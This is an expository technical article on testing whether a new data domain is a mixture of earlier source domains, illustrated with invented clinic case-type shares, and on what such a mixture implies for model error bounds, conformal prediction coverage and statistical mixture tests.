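# Testing whether a new domain is a mixture of earlier domains, and what a failed fit shows

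## What it means for a new domain to be a mixture of old ones

Machine-learning systems often learn from data collected in several settings, such as different hospitals or countries. Researchers call each setting a domain and treat it as a probability distribution, which specifies how often each kind of example occurs there. When a system is used in a domain that supplied no training data, its error rates from the old domains may not hold. How far to trust them depends partly on how the new domain differs from the old ones. It may only combine them in a different proportion, like a hospital that takes half its patients from the district of one training hospital and half from the district of another. Or it may have features that no mixture of the old domains reproduces.

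Data can help decide between these possibilities, because "the new domain is a mixture of the old ones" is a statistical hypothesis that samples can contradict. Population geneticists have long run such tests on human ancestry. Machine learning researchers took up the general form late. In *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Chau, Schrab and colleagues proposed what they believe is the first version that assumes no particular shape for the distributions.

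### Sources, weights and the gap

A source domain is one that supplied data before deployment. The target domain is the one in which the system will now run. Write P₁ to Pₖ for the source distributions and Q for the target. To draw an example from a mixture of the sources, pick a source at random, taking source i with probability wᵢ, and then draw one example from it. The target is a mixture of the sources if some choice of the wᵢ gives

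$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i P_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i = 1.$$

The numbers wᵢ are the mixture weights, and the set of all possible mixtures is the convex hull of the sources. With two sources, the hull is the line segment that joins them. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching* (Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) defines the hull this way and, for a target outside it, uses the nearest mixture and the target's distance from that mixture. This distance is the gap, which is zero when the target lies in the hull. The residual is the target minus its nearest mixture, so it is positive where the target has more probability than the mixture and negative where it has less.

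Suppose two clinics have supplied training data for a system, and their cases fall into types A, B and C. Two more clinics now want to use the system.

| Clinic | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (source) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Second (source) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Third (target) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Fourth (target) | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

If the first clinic has weight w, the mixture contains a share 0.2 + 0.4w of type A, 0.30 of type B and 0.5 − 0.4w of type C. Setting w to 0.5 reproduces the third clinic exactly. No weight reproduces the fourth, because the mixture's share of type B is always 0.30. Its nearest mixture is again the equal one, which leaves a residual of (−0.05, +0.10, −0.05). The usual distance here is total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. For a list of categories, it equals half the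 sum of the absolute differences, so the gap is 0.10. Every case type at the fourth clinic also appears at the old ones, so a target can fall outside the hull without containing any new kind of example.

There can be more than one nearest mixture. In total variation, any weight on the first clinic from 0.375 to 0.625 leaves the fourth clinic at the same distance of 0.10. At 0.375 the residual is (0, +0.10, −0.10), so the whole shortfall is in type C, while at 0.625 it is all in type A. In Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences), the equal mixture is the single nearest one. The surplus of type B is the same for all these weights and can be trusted, but how the shortfall divides between A and C depends on the choice of distance.

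A coarse distance can even hide the gap. Albuquerque and colleagues measure the gap with a divergence that compares domains only on the sets of inputs that some classifier in a fixed family can pick out. If the family could only separate type A from the rest, a weight of 0.375 would match the fourth clinic's share of A exactly, and the gap would be zero even though the target is not a mixture.

The hull also depends on which sources are available. If we add a source clinic with shares (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), the fourth clinic becomes a mixture, with half from the new source and a quarter from each of the old ones. Albuquerque and colleagues conclude that diverse sources make an unseen domain more likely to lie in the hull. But with three sources that treat only type A, only type B and only type C, every possible clinic is a mixture, so membership in the hull does not distinguish one clinic from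 another.

Extra sources can also make the weights ambiguous. If the third clinic were a source, a target identical to it could have weight one on that clinic, equal weights on the first two, or any mixture of those two choices. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) assumes linearly independent components, meaning that no component is a weighted sum of the others (with negative weights allowed), so that the weights can be identified from the data. Whether the target is in the hull has a definite answer even when the weights are not unique.

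### Why comparing with the pooled data is a different question

Software that monitors deployed models commonly runs a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. It compares incoming data with the training data pooled from all sources. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, describe a vision model trained on pictures from day and night. Each night the incoming batch differs from the full training set, so the test raises an alarm that is correct but useless, because the model has already trained on night pictures. Operators often respond by making the detector less sensitive, which also makes it worse at finding the changes they care about.

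The clinics show that a domain can differ from the pool and still be a mixture. Suppose the first clinic supplied 8,000 records and the second 2,000. The pool then has shares (0.52, 0.30, 0.18), and the third clinic is at a total variation distance of 0.12 from it. With enough records, a two-sample test will reject the hypothesis that the third clinic and the pool have the same distribution, although the third clinic is an exact mixture. A clinic with shares (0.49, 0.36, 0.15) is only 0.06 from the pool but is not a mixture, because its share of B is wrong. So a clinic that isn't a mixture can be closer to the pool than one that is. A domain's distance from the pool is still an upper bound on its distance from the nearest mixture, because the pool is itself a mixture.

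The ordinary null hypothesis is Q = P for one fixed P, and the mixture null hypothesis is that Q lies in the hull of P₁ to Pₖ. The two are the same when there is only one source. Chau and colleagues motivate the mixture version with a scientist who has insulin measurements from several hospitals in one country and does not know how representative each hospital is. If she knew, she could fix the weights and run the ordinary test. Giving every hospital equal weight is also a specific assumption about the population, and the test result would depend on it. In the clinic example, a test with equal weights would accept the third clinic but reject one with shares (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), even though that clinic is also a mixture, with weights 0.75 and 0.25.

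In Cobb and Van Looveren's alternative remedy, the operator names a context that may change, such as the time of day or the subpopulation, and the test looks for differences between old and new data within the same context. This method is closely related to the mixture test and can handle contexts that vary continuously. However, it requires a context value for every example, including the new ones, whereas the mixture test requires only the source of each old example.

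### Mixing is not averaging

"Convex hull" and "interpolation" are also used to describe individual data points. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) count a new sample as interpolation when it falls inside the convex hull of the training points, meaning it is a weighted average of them. They argue that this almost surely never happens in data with more than 100 dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses the same definition and notes that test points can fall outside the hull even when they come from the same distribution as the training points, since in high dimensions most of the volume lies near the boundary. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, fall outside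 the hull of the training images, but much closer to it than random points would.

Whether a new domain's images lie inside the hull of the training images does not determine whether the domain is a mixture. If the new domain has exactly the distribution of one source, it is a mixture with weight one on that source, and its gap is zero even if all its images lie outside the hull. A domain can also lie inside the hull without being a mixture. Suppose one source produces readings very near 0 and another produces readings very near 10. A reading of 5 is well inside the hull because it is the average of 0 and 10, but no mixture of the two sources produces it, because a mixture draws each example from one source and never averages examples together.

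Moving a parameter halfway between two domains does not necessarily produce a mixture of them, though it is easy to mistake the result for one. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang, 2021) gives a counterexample in which one source is uniform between 0 and 2, the other is uniform between 2 and 4, and the target is uniform between 1 and 3. The target is midway between the sources, and they cover every value it can take. But any mixture that puts probability between 1 and 2 must put just as much between 0 and 1, where the target has none. The total variation distance between the target and any mixture of the sources is 0.5.

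A Gaussian centred between two others is likewise not a mixture of them. An equal mixture of two well-separated Gaussians has two humps, while the Gaussian between them has one. *Moment Alignment* (2025), which explicitly assumes that the target is a mixture of the sources, remarks that Gaussian sources satisfy this assumption and mentions the known result that enough Gaussians can approximate any smooth distribution. That result depends on choosing the Gaussians freely, but a developer has only the sources that happened to supply data, and the mixtures of a few fixed Gaussians make up only a small set of distributions.

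The confusion between lying between two domains and being a mixture of them is easier to miss with images. In *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) train networks on pictures of birds and cats rotated by 0 and 60 degrees, then test them on rotations from 30 degrees upwards. They describe good performance on the "interpolated distribution" of the training data. Thirty degrees lies between 0 and 60, but a mixture of the two training domains contains only pictures rotated by 0 or 60 degrees (leaving aside unusual collections that look the same at every angle). If the network performs well at 30 degrees, this is evidence about how it handles nearby angles, not about the mixture property.

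Their formal definition of out-of-distribution data is also stricter than being outside the hull. The target must lie further from every mixture than a threshold that is at least as large as the distance between any two mixtures. If we applied this definition using total variation, the threshold for the clinics would be at least 0.40, the distance between the first and the second, so the fourth clinic, with its gap of 0.10, would not count as out-of-distribution. If two sources are as far apart as the distance allows, no target can qualify. The error bound that Zhang and colleagues prove instead uses plain membership of the hull, which is also what a mixture test examines.

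### Inputs alone, or inputs with their labels

So far, a domain has been a distribution over case types, which leaves out what the model predicts. In a prediction task, each example has an input and a label, so the mixture can be over inputs only or over inputs and labels jointly. Albuquerque and colleagues form the hull from the input distributions and keep a separate labelling function for each domain. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Multiple-Source Adaptation with Limited Target Labeled Data*, mix the joint distributions and assume that the target is close to one of these mixtures.

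A joint mixture is always an input mixture with the same weights, but an input mixture need not be a joint mixture. Let the label be whether a patient needs treatment, and suppose that 20% of type-B patients need it at both old clinics and 60% at the third, while the rates for types A and C are the same at all three. The case types at the third clinic are still an exact equal mixture of those at the old clinics. But type-B patients who need treatment make up 6% of all cases in any mixture of the old clinics and 18% at the third, so the joint gap is 0.12. This gap cannot be detected from unlabelled data. Tasche (2023) states the general point that joint distributions with the same input distribution look identical in unlabelled target data, and only an assumption about how the domain has changed can separate them. Error guarantees also need such an assumption.

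The labelling rule of a mixture can depend on how common each type of case is in each domain. Suppose type-A patients need treatment half the time at the first clinic and a tenth of the time at the second. Albuquerque and colleagues combine labelling functions by taking their weighted average, which gives a rate of 0.30 with equal weights. But in an equal mixture of the patients, three quarters of the type-A cases come from the first clinic, so the rate is 0.40. The two calculations agree when all domains share one labelling rule.

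In that simpler situation, called covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation of label to input stays the same. Under covariate shift, an input mixture is also a joint mixture. Covariate shift does not guarantee that the target is a mixture, since the fourth clinic could treat each case type as the old clinics do and still have too much of type B to be a mixture of them.

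Under label shift, the class proportions change but the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. Lecestre gives the example of an epidemic, in which more of the people tested have the disease but its symptoms stay the same. The target inputs are then a mixture whose sources are the classes, so a single labelled data set from one hospital provides two sources, the sick and the healthy. How easily the data can contradict the mixture assumption depends on the inputs. If 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy have a fever, a fever rate of 45% fits a population that is half sick, but any rate between 10% and 80% fits some proportion, so one yes-or-no symptom will seldom contradict the assumption. With a dozen symptoms, the hull of the two classes is a line segment in a space with many more dimensions, and a target can fall outside it in many ways. Lecestre also allows for an extra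 component that belongs to none of the classes. This idea leads to the unexplained share, which is the smallest fraction of the target that must come from something other than the sources.

Mixture component shift is an older name for any case in which fixed components change their proportions from one domain to the next. *Gated Domain Units for Multi-source Domain Generalization* (2022) builds on this idea by treating both the training domains and the new domain as combinations of the same hidden distributions. The hull of these hidden components can be much larger than the hull of the observed domains. For example, all four clinics are mixtures of pure types A, B and C, but the fourth is not a mixture of the first two. A fit to the observed domains can therefore fail even when only the proportions of the hidden components have changed, if the proportions that changed never varied across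 the old domains.

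## What a mixture guarantees about a model's error

When the target is a mixture of the sources, with inputs and labels taken jointly, the error of any fixed model at the target follows from its errors at the sources. Let L(h(x), y) be the loss when model h receives input x and the true label is y. For a classifier, the usual loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the expected loss is the error rate. If R with subscript P stands for the expected loss under a distribution P, then

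$$R_Q(h) = \sum_{x,y} Q(x,y)\,L(h(x),y) = \sum_i w_i \sum_{x,y} P_i(x,y)\,L(h(x),y) = \sum_i w_i R_{P_i}(h) \le \max_i R_{P_i}(h).$$

The second equality substitutes the definition of a mixture and changes the order of the sums. If a model errs on 4% of cases at the first clinic and 10% at the second, it errs on 7% of cases in an equal mixture and 5.5% in a mixture with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. No mixture of the two gives an error above 10%, so an operator who knows that the target is a mixture can use that limit without knowing the weights.

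The argument holds however the model was trained and however similar the sources are. It requires the model to be the same at every site, and the 4% and 10% must be true error rates, whereas estimates from held-out data have sampling error. It also applies only to measures that average over single examples. The guarantee fails for the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, because this measure compares pairs of patients. If healthy and sick patients score 0.1 and 0.2 at one clinic, and 0.8 and 0.9 at another, the ranking is perfect at each clinic and the area is 1. In an equal mixture of the two, with as many sick as healthy patients at each clinic, a quarter of the pairs have a sick patient scoring 0.2 and a healthy one scoring 0.8, so the area falls to 0.75.

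### Combining one predictor per source

A learner may have a separate accurate predictor for each source, rather than a single model, and be unable to pool the data for reasons such as privacy or storage. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018) study this case in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*. The learner has to combine the predictors without knowing which mixture of the sources the target will be.

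Averaging the source predictors' outputs with fixed weights can fail badly. In *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) recall from their earlier work that in some cases every such average errs half the time, although each predictor is perfect on its own source. For example, one clinic might see only adults, all of whom need treatment, while another sees only children, none of whom do. The first clinic's predictor always outputs 1 and the second's always outputs 0, so an average with weight v on the first outputs v for every patient. On an equal mixture of the two clinics' patients, its absolute error is 1 − v for adults and v for children, so the mean error is one half whatever v is.

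The remedy is to let the weights depend on the input. Mansour and colleagues' distribution-weighted combination is

$$h_w(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{w_i P_i(x)}{\sum_{j} w_j P_j(x)}\, h_i(x).$$

By Bayes' rule, the fraction is the probability that an example with input x came from source i, given mixture weights w. The combination gives an adult the first predictor's answer and a child the second's, so it makes no error. For the clinics with case types A, B and C, equal mixture weights give the first clinic's predictor a weight of 0.75 on type A, 0.5 on type B and about 0.17 on type C.

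To see why this works in general, assume that all domains share one labelling function f and that the loss is convex, which means that the loss of an average prediction is at most the average of the losses. Let ε be the largest loss that any predictor has on its own source. On the mixture with weights w,

$$\sum_x P_w(x)\,L(h_w(x),f(x)) \le \sum_x \sum_i w_i P_i(x)\,L(h_i(x),f(x)) = \sum_i w_i R_{P_i}(h_i) \le \varepsilon,$$

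where P with subscript w is the mixture itself. Its probability cancels the denominator of the combination rule, so each predictor counts only to the extent that its own source supplied the example. A fixed average lacks this cancellation and relies on predictors for inputs they never saw in training.

This proof uses the weights of the mixture that the model will face. Remarkably, one choice of weights serves for every mixture. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2017), in *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems*, prove it with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous map from the set of possible weights to itself must leave some point unchanged. Their map moves weight towards the sources on which the combined predictor does worse than average. At a point that the map leaves unchanged, no source does appreciably worse than the average. The average is the loss on the mixture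 with those same weights, which the convexity argument keeps near ε. The combination is then a single fixed model with a loss near ε on every source, and the weighted-average argument extends this to every mixture. (The full rule also adds a small uniform distribution to the sources so that the denominator is never zero.)

The existence proof does not show how to find the weights. Hoffman and colleagues (2018) give an algorithm that searches for weights giving equal loss on all sources. They prove only that it reaches a stationary point, but report that in practice it reaches the best solution. For models that assign a probability to each pair of input and label, they also drop the assumption that the sources share a labelling rule. If the combination weights use the joint distributions, the loss stays near ε for every joint mixture, even when the sources label the same input differently.

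All these rules need the probability of an input under each source, which is hard to estimate for images or long records. In the 2017 paper, Hoffman and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds with estimated distributions, but weakens as the estimates diverge from the true ones. In their experiment on review sentiment, they estimated the probabilities with a simple language model based on pairs of adjacent words.

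### Error bounds for a target outside the hull

When the target lies outside the hull, the gap still bounds the classifier's error. Total variation distance limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions, and a classification error is such an event. The error on the target is therefore at most the error on the nearest mixture plus the gap, provided that the gap compares joint distributions.

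The fourth clinic, with its surplus of type-B cases, shows how loose the ceiling can be. Suppose the model recommends treatment only for type C, and 1% of type-A patients, 6% of type-B patients and 84% of type-C patients need treatment at every clinic. The model then errs on 1%, 6% and 16% of the three types, which gives the error rates of 4% and 10% at the old clinics. Because the clinics share a labelling rule, the fourth clinic's joint gap equals its input gap of 0.10. The equal mixture puts the ceiling at 17%, and the nearest mixture with weight 0.625 on the first clinic lowers it to 16.25%. The actual error is 6.75%, which is lower than on the equal mixture because the extra type-B patients replace type-A and type-C patients on whom the model errs more often on average. The ceiling is much higher than the actual error because it has to allow for a model that is wrong about every surplus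 patient.

Mansour and colleagues bound the error by comparing probabilities as ratios instead of differences. For any target Q, there is a distribution-weighted combination with

$$R_Q(h_w) \le \bigl(d_\alpha(Q\,\|\,\mathcal{P})\;\varepsilon\bigr)^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}} M^{\frac{1}{\alpha}}, \qquad d_\alpha(Q\,\|\,P) = \left[\sum_x \frac{Q(x)^{\alpha}}{P(x)^{\alpha-1}}\right]^{\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}.$$

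Here ε is again the largest loss of a predictor on its own source, M is the largest possible loss, and α is any number above 1. d is the exponential of the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much one distribution differs from another. For the hull 𝒫, d is the smallest value that any mixture achieves. This minimum is 1 when the target is a mixture and larger otherwise. As α grows, d approaches the largest ratio Q(x)/P(x), and the bound approaches that ratio times ε. When the target is in the hull, this limit is the same as the original guarantee.

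The underlying inequality also applies to one fixed model, with its error on a mixture in place of ε. The largest ratio of the fourth clinic's case shares to the equal mixture's is 0.40/0.30, for type B, so the ceiling is four thirds of 7%, or 9.3%. This is much closer to the true 6.75% than the ceiling from total variation. The ceiling depends on α, however. At α = 2 it rises to 27%, because the bound takes a square root, even though the divergence term is only 1.05. The ratio would also become infinite if 1% of the target's patients had a fourth case type that no source had recorded. The bound would then put no limit on the error, whereas the new type by itself would add only about one percentage point to the ceiling from total variation.

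Mansour and colleagues show that the inequality relating a model's loss on a mixture to its loss on the target cannot be improved much without further assumptions. They construct a target at a chosen divergence by raising the probability of exactly the inputs the predictor gets wrong, and the predictor's loss on that target comes close to the bound.

The bound of Albuquerque and colleagues has an explicit term for the distance to the hull:

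$$R_Q(h) \le \sum_i w_i R_{P_i}(h) + \gamma + D + \Lambda.$$

The weights are those of the mixture nearest to the target, and γ is the target's divergence from that mixture. D is the largest divergence between any two sources. Both γ and D are H-divergences, the classifier-based distances introduced earlier, on a scale that doubles the difference in probability. Λ is the average difference between the target's labelling function and the weighted combination of the sources' labelling functions.

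The term D remains in the bound even when the target is in the hull. If the family of classifiers can separate every combination of case types, D is 0.80, because the two old clinics differ by 0.40 in total variation. For the third clinic, an exact mixture, the bound is then 87%, while the weighted average gives exactly 7%. The bound is therefore of little use for forecasting error here. Albuquerque and colleagues use it to motivate training an encoder that makes the sources hard to tell apart, which reduces D. In *MADG*, Dayal, Cenkeramaddi and colleagues (2023) prove a version for a loss that also counts how confidently a classifier separates the labels. Their bound contains the same two terms for distance to the hull and divergence between sources.

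What an operator can evaluate before any target labels arrive differs from term to term:

| Quantity | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Error of the model at each source | Labelled source data |
| Largest divergence between sources | Source inputs, with a record of which source each came from |
| Mixture weights and gap for the inputs | Source and target inputs |
| Rényi divergence of the target inputs from the hull | Source and target inputs, and good estimates of their probabilities |
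| Difference in labelling, or gap for the joint distributions | Labelled target data |

Anything that depends only on the inputs can be measured without target labels. The last row requires those labels, and it can matter more than all the others.

### When the inputs match and the labels have changed

As described earlier, a change in treatment rates at the third clinic does not show up in unlabelled data. To see how it affects a model's error, suppose a resistant strain reaches the district and 66% of the type-B patients there need treatment instead of 6%. Nothing else changes, and the model still recommends treatment only for type C.

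| Case type | Share of patients | Error at the old clinics | Error at the third clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1% | 1% |
| B | 0.30 | 6% | 66% |
| C | 0.30 | 16% | 16% |
| All types | 1.00 | 7% on the equal mixture | 25% |

The 25% error is two and a half times that of the worst source. The input gap is still zero, so a mixture test on case types cannot detect the change. Monitoring the model's recommendations or confidence would not help either, because both are functions of the inputs, whose distribution has not changed. The weighted-average theorem does not apply because the joint distribution is not a mixture. Type-B patients who need treatment make up 19.8% of cases instead of 1.8%, so the joint gap is 0.18. The error equals the equal mixture's 7% plus this gap, which is the maximum that the total variation bound allows.

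An input test therefore supports a claim about error only under an assumption such as covariate shift, which requires type-B patients to need treatment at the same rate everywhere. Hoffman and colleagues defend a shared labelling rule by noting that a picture of a dog shows a dog whether it comes from a personal album or a large database. This argument is convincing for pictures of dogs but less so for treatment decisions, which depend on local strains and guidelines as well as on what the record contains. Assuming label shift instead also rules out different treatment rates in domains with the same input distribution, because that distribution then determines the class proportions, and therefore the whole joint distribution, as long as the classes differ in their inputs.

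Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, make a weaker assumption about labels. They assume that the target's label probabilities for a given input are a weighted average of those at the sources, with the same weights for every input, and they let the input distribution vary in a small neighbourhood of the observed target inputs. They train a classifier for the worst case within these limits. If half of the type-A patients need treatment at one old clinic and a tenth at another, the rate at the target clinic can be anywhere from 10% to 50%. If the rate for type B is 6% at both old clinics, the assumption rules out a rate of 66% at the target. Unlabelled data cannot confirm this assumption or covariate shift.

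A labelled sample of fifty random cases from the third clinic would be enough to reveal the problem. If the true error were 10%, the highest that any mixture allows, the model would get ten or more of the fifty wrong about 2.5% of the time. At the actual error of 25%, it would do so about 84% of the time. Checking each case type separately would give even clearer evidence. About fifteen of the fifty patients would be of type B, and about ten of those would need treatment, compared with the one expected from the old clinics' data. Measuring the error on a labelled sample tests whether it stays within the mixture's limit, which is the guarantee the operator wanted, but does not establish that the target is a mixture.

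### Accepting or rejecting a target by its effect on error

In the theory of testable learning with distribution shift, a learner receives labelled training data and unlabelled target inputs. It either accepts and outputs a model with an error guarantee, or rejects. It must accept, with high probability, when the training and target inputs have the same distribution. The theory does not address which set of distributions the target belongs to.

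The guarantee needs a benchmark that the learner can evaluate. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposes one called shift multiaccuracy. For a model h and a fixed family F of classifiers, the shift multiaccuracy error is

$$\mathrm{SMAE}(h) = \sup_{f \in F}\Bigl(\Pr_{\text{target}}[h(x) \ne f(x)] - \Pr_{\text{train}}[y \ne f(x)]\Bigr).$$

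It is small when h disagrees with each classifier f on the target inputs hardly more often than f errs on the training data. Computing it takes training labels but no target labels. Now let f* be the classifier in F with the smallest sum of training and target errors, and call this sum λ. Whenever h errs on a target case, either f* errs on it too or h and f* disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of f* plus the disagreement, and the disagreement is at most the training error of f* plus SMAE(h). Together these give

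$$\text{target error of } h \le \mathrm{SMAE}(h) + \lambda.$$

Older bounds of this kind also included the smallest training error achievable within the family, and Stavropoulos shows how to train a model so that this term disappears. The algorithm he analyses multiplies the model's outputs by various powers and products of the input variables, and rejects if the averages differ too much between the training and target data. He also proves that, even for linear classifiers with Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, a broad class of algorithms needs time that grows at least as fast as d to a power of order 1/ε to achieve this guarantee, where ε is now the permitted excess error.

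The method cannot detect changed labels, because the change appears in λ, which Stavropoulos notes cannot generally be estimated without test labels. In the third clinic example, let the training data be an equal pool of the old clinics and let F contain all eight rules that make one decision per case type. The model that treats only type C has a shift multiaccuracy error of 0.07 whether or not the resistant strain has arrived. The strain raises λ from 0.14 to 0.32, but nobody can detect this without labels. Stavropoulos's learner would output a different, randomised model, but it must also accept with or without the strain, because the inputs match the training data.

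It is also not a mixture test. The theory covers one training distribution. The learner must accept a target whose inputs have that same distribution, but it may reject any other. A learner trained on unequal amounts of data from the old clinics could therefore reject the third clinic even though it is a mixture of them. The learner could also accept a target outside the hull if the difference does not matter for any classifier in the family. This second property is useful to an operator who cares about error and not about where the data came from.

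### Prediction sets that rely on the hull

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This probability, called coverage, is an average over individual examples, like the error rate. So if coverage is at least 90% on every source, it is also at least 90% on every joint mixture of them.

Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, build such sets. For each source and each candidate label, they compute a p-value that compares the candidate with held-out labelled examples from that source. The final set includes every label whose p-value is at least 0.1 for at least one source, so it is the union of the sets for the individual sources. The usual method, calibrating on pooled data, guarantees coverage only for the pool's own mixture. If the pool has 8,000 records from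 the first clinic and 2,000 from the second, coverage could be 95% at the first and 70% at the second and still average the guaranteed 90%. Coverage at the third clinic, an equal mixture of the two, would then be 82.5%.

The union can be large when the sets it combines do not overlap much. Yang and Jin show that with a well-chosen score the method approaches the smallest possible sets, and that those smallest sets have almost exactly the required coverage on at least one source. In tests on satellite images and medical service data, they report sets that were often close in size to those for a single source.

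Other methods assume that the test distribution lies in the hull. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) treats it as an unknown mixture of the training distributions and trains the model to reduce the loss of coverage. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption but aims for coverage at each input, because prediction sets that reach 90% coverage overall can still miss far more often for one kind of patient. The method transforms test inputs to resemble the calibration data, forms a prediction set there and transforms it back. In each trial of the main experiments, the test sets were 100 random mixtures of three sources, and coverage came close to the intended 90%. These results are therefore evidence about performance inside the hull. Xu, Chen and colleagues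 report that coverage also held up well in a separate experiment with artificially altered labels, but there they had trained the method on ten environments altered in the same way.

*Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) points out that, without some assumption about the target, no informative prediction set can in general guarantee coverage for every possible target, even with a single source. It assumes covariate shift instead of membership in the hull. This allows input distributions that no mixture of the sources produces, but with a small deviation from the intended coverage. The resistant strain at the third clinic violates both assumptions. The joint distribution there is 0.18 from the nearest mixture, so a set with 90% coverage on each old clinic could fall to 72% at the third, even though the case types fit perfectly.

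## How the test is built: fit the weights, measure the gap, set the threshold

Several of these guarantees assume that the target is a mixture of the sources, and an operator with data from every domain can test that assumption. The operator first chooses a representation, meaning what to record about each example, such as its case type or a model's score for it, and then a distance between distributions of those records. The operator then finds the mixture weights that minimise the distance to the target, and the remaining distance is the estimated gap. Sampling error means this gap is almost never exactly zero, even when the target is a mixture, so the test rejects the mixture assumption only when the gap is larger than sampling error would usually make it.

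Suppose the operator knows the case shares at the first two clinics exactly and has 200 records from the third. Every mixture has 30% of type B, and adjusting the weight can balance types A and C, so the estimated gap in total variation is the difference between 30% and the sample's share of type B. That share has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, so an estimated gap of three points is unremarkable even though the true gap is zero. With a threshold of 6.3 points, the test rejects a true mixture about 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. The power of a test is its probability of rejecting a target that lies outside the hull by a stated amount. For the fourth clinic, whose true gap is ten points, the power is about 85%.

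The test only needs to check the fitted mixture. *Testing Mixtures of Discrete Distributions* (2019) explains why for two sources. If the target is a mixture, a good fitting method finds a mixture close to it. If the target is far from every mixture, it is also far from the fitted one.

### Two classes and one score

The simplest version of the test has two sources and one number per example. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, developed it for quantification, the task of estimating how common each class is in unlabelled data. Their sources are the two classes in a labelled data set, say healthy and sick patients, and the number is a score, such as a model's estimate of the probability of disease. Label shift makes the target a mixture of the two classes. The scores alone are still a mixture if they keep their distribution within each class, even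 if the rest of the record changes.

For each possible score, let F̂₀ and F̂₁ be the shares of healthy and sick patients in the labelled sample who score at or below it, and let F̂ with subscript Q be the same share in the target sample. The test statistic is

$$T = \min_{0 \le \theta \le 1} d\bigl(\theta \hat F_1 + (1-\theta)\hat F_0,\; \hat F_Q\bigr),$$

where θ is the proportion of sick patients. The distance d can be the Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest difference between the two curves at any score. The shares below are invented to show what T measures.

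| Score at or below | Healthy | Sick | Target | Proportion sick that would match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 45% |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 62% |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 56% |

Each row can be fitted exactly, but each requires a different proportion of sick patients. The best compromise is 54%, which misses the first two rows by 0.048 in opposite directions, so T is 0.048 at these cut-offs. With 100 patients in the target sample, each target share has a standard error of about 0.05, so sampling error could explain this value of T. Sampling error in the target can no longer explain it with 10,000 patients, when the standard error is about 0.005.

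Vaz and colleagues find out how large T would be for a true mixture by simulation:

1. Compute T from the real data, and estimate the proportion θ of sick patients in the target.
2. Smooth the labelled scores into two density curves, one for healthy patients and one for sick patients.
3. Draw new healthy and sick samples from the two curves, each as large as the original sample. Draw a new target sample in which each score comes from the sick curve with probability θ and otherwise from the healthy curve.
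4. Compute T for the simulated data, minimising over the proportion again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and compare the observed T with the simulated values.

As printed, the algorithm's last line returns the fraction of simulated values that are at or below the observed one. A very bad fit would then give a result near 1, and an operator who rejected results below 0.05 would reject the targets that fit best. A p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a statistic at least as large as the observed one, so the comparison has to run the other way. The line is probably a misprint, because in their simulations Vaz and colleagues report high power against targets that are not mixtures. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, use the correct direction for a related set of tests. With B simulations, the formula is

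$$p\text{-value} = \frac{1 + \#\{j : T_j \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator counts the observed data set along with the simulated ones, which keeps the p-value above zero. With 99 simulations, the p-value is at most 0.05 if no more than four simulated values equal or exceed the observed one.

A small p-value is evidence against label shift, because label shift implies that the target is a mixture. But the target can also be a mixture without label shift. Vaz and colleagues give the example of a target in which healthy and sick patients all score as the sick did in the old data. A mixture with 100% sick patients fits this target perfectly, even though the healthy patients' scores have changed.

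### Several sources and a kernel

A single score discards most of what a record contains. For richer data, a convenient distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two distributions through the average similarity of their examples. A function K, called a kernel, gives the similarity of any two examples. It might be close to 1 for two nearly identical X-rays and close to 0 for two very different ones. For distributions P and Q,

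$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,K(X,X') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,K(X,Y) + \mathbb{E}\,K(Y,Y'),$$

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Key, Gretton and colleagues (2021), in *Composite Goodness-of-fit Tests with Kernels*, test whether data could have come from any member of a family of distributions, using the smallest MMD between the data and the family. If the family is the set of all mixtures of the sources, this is a mixture test.

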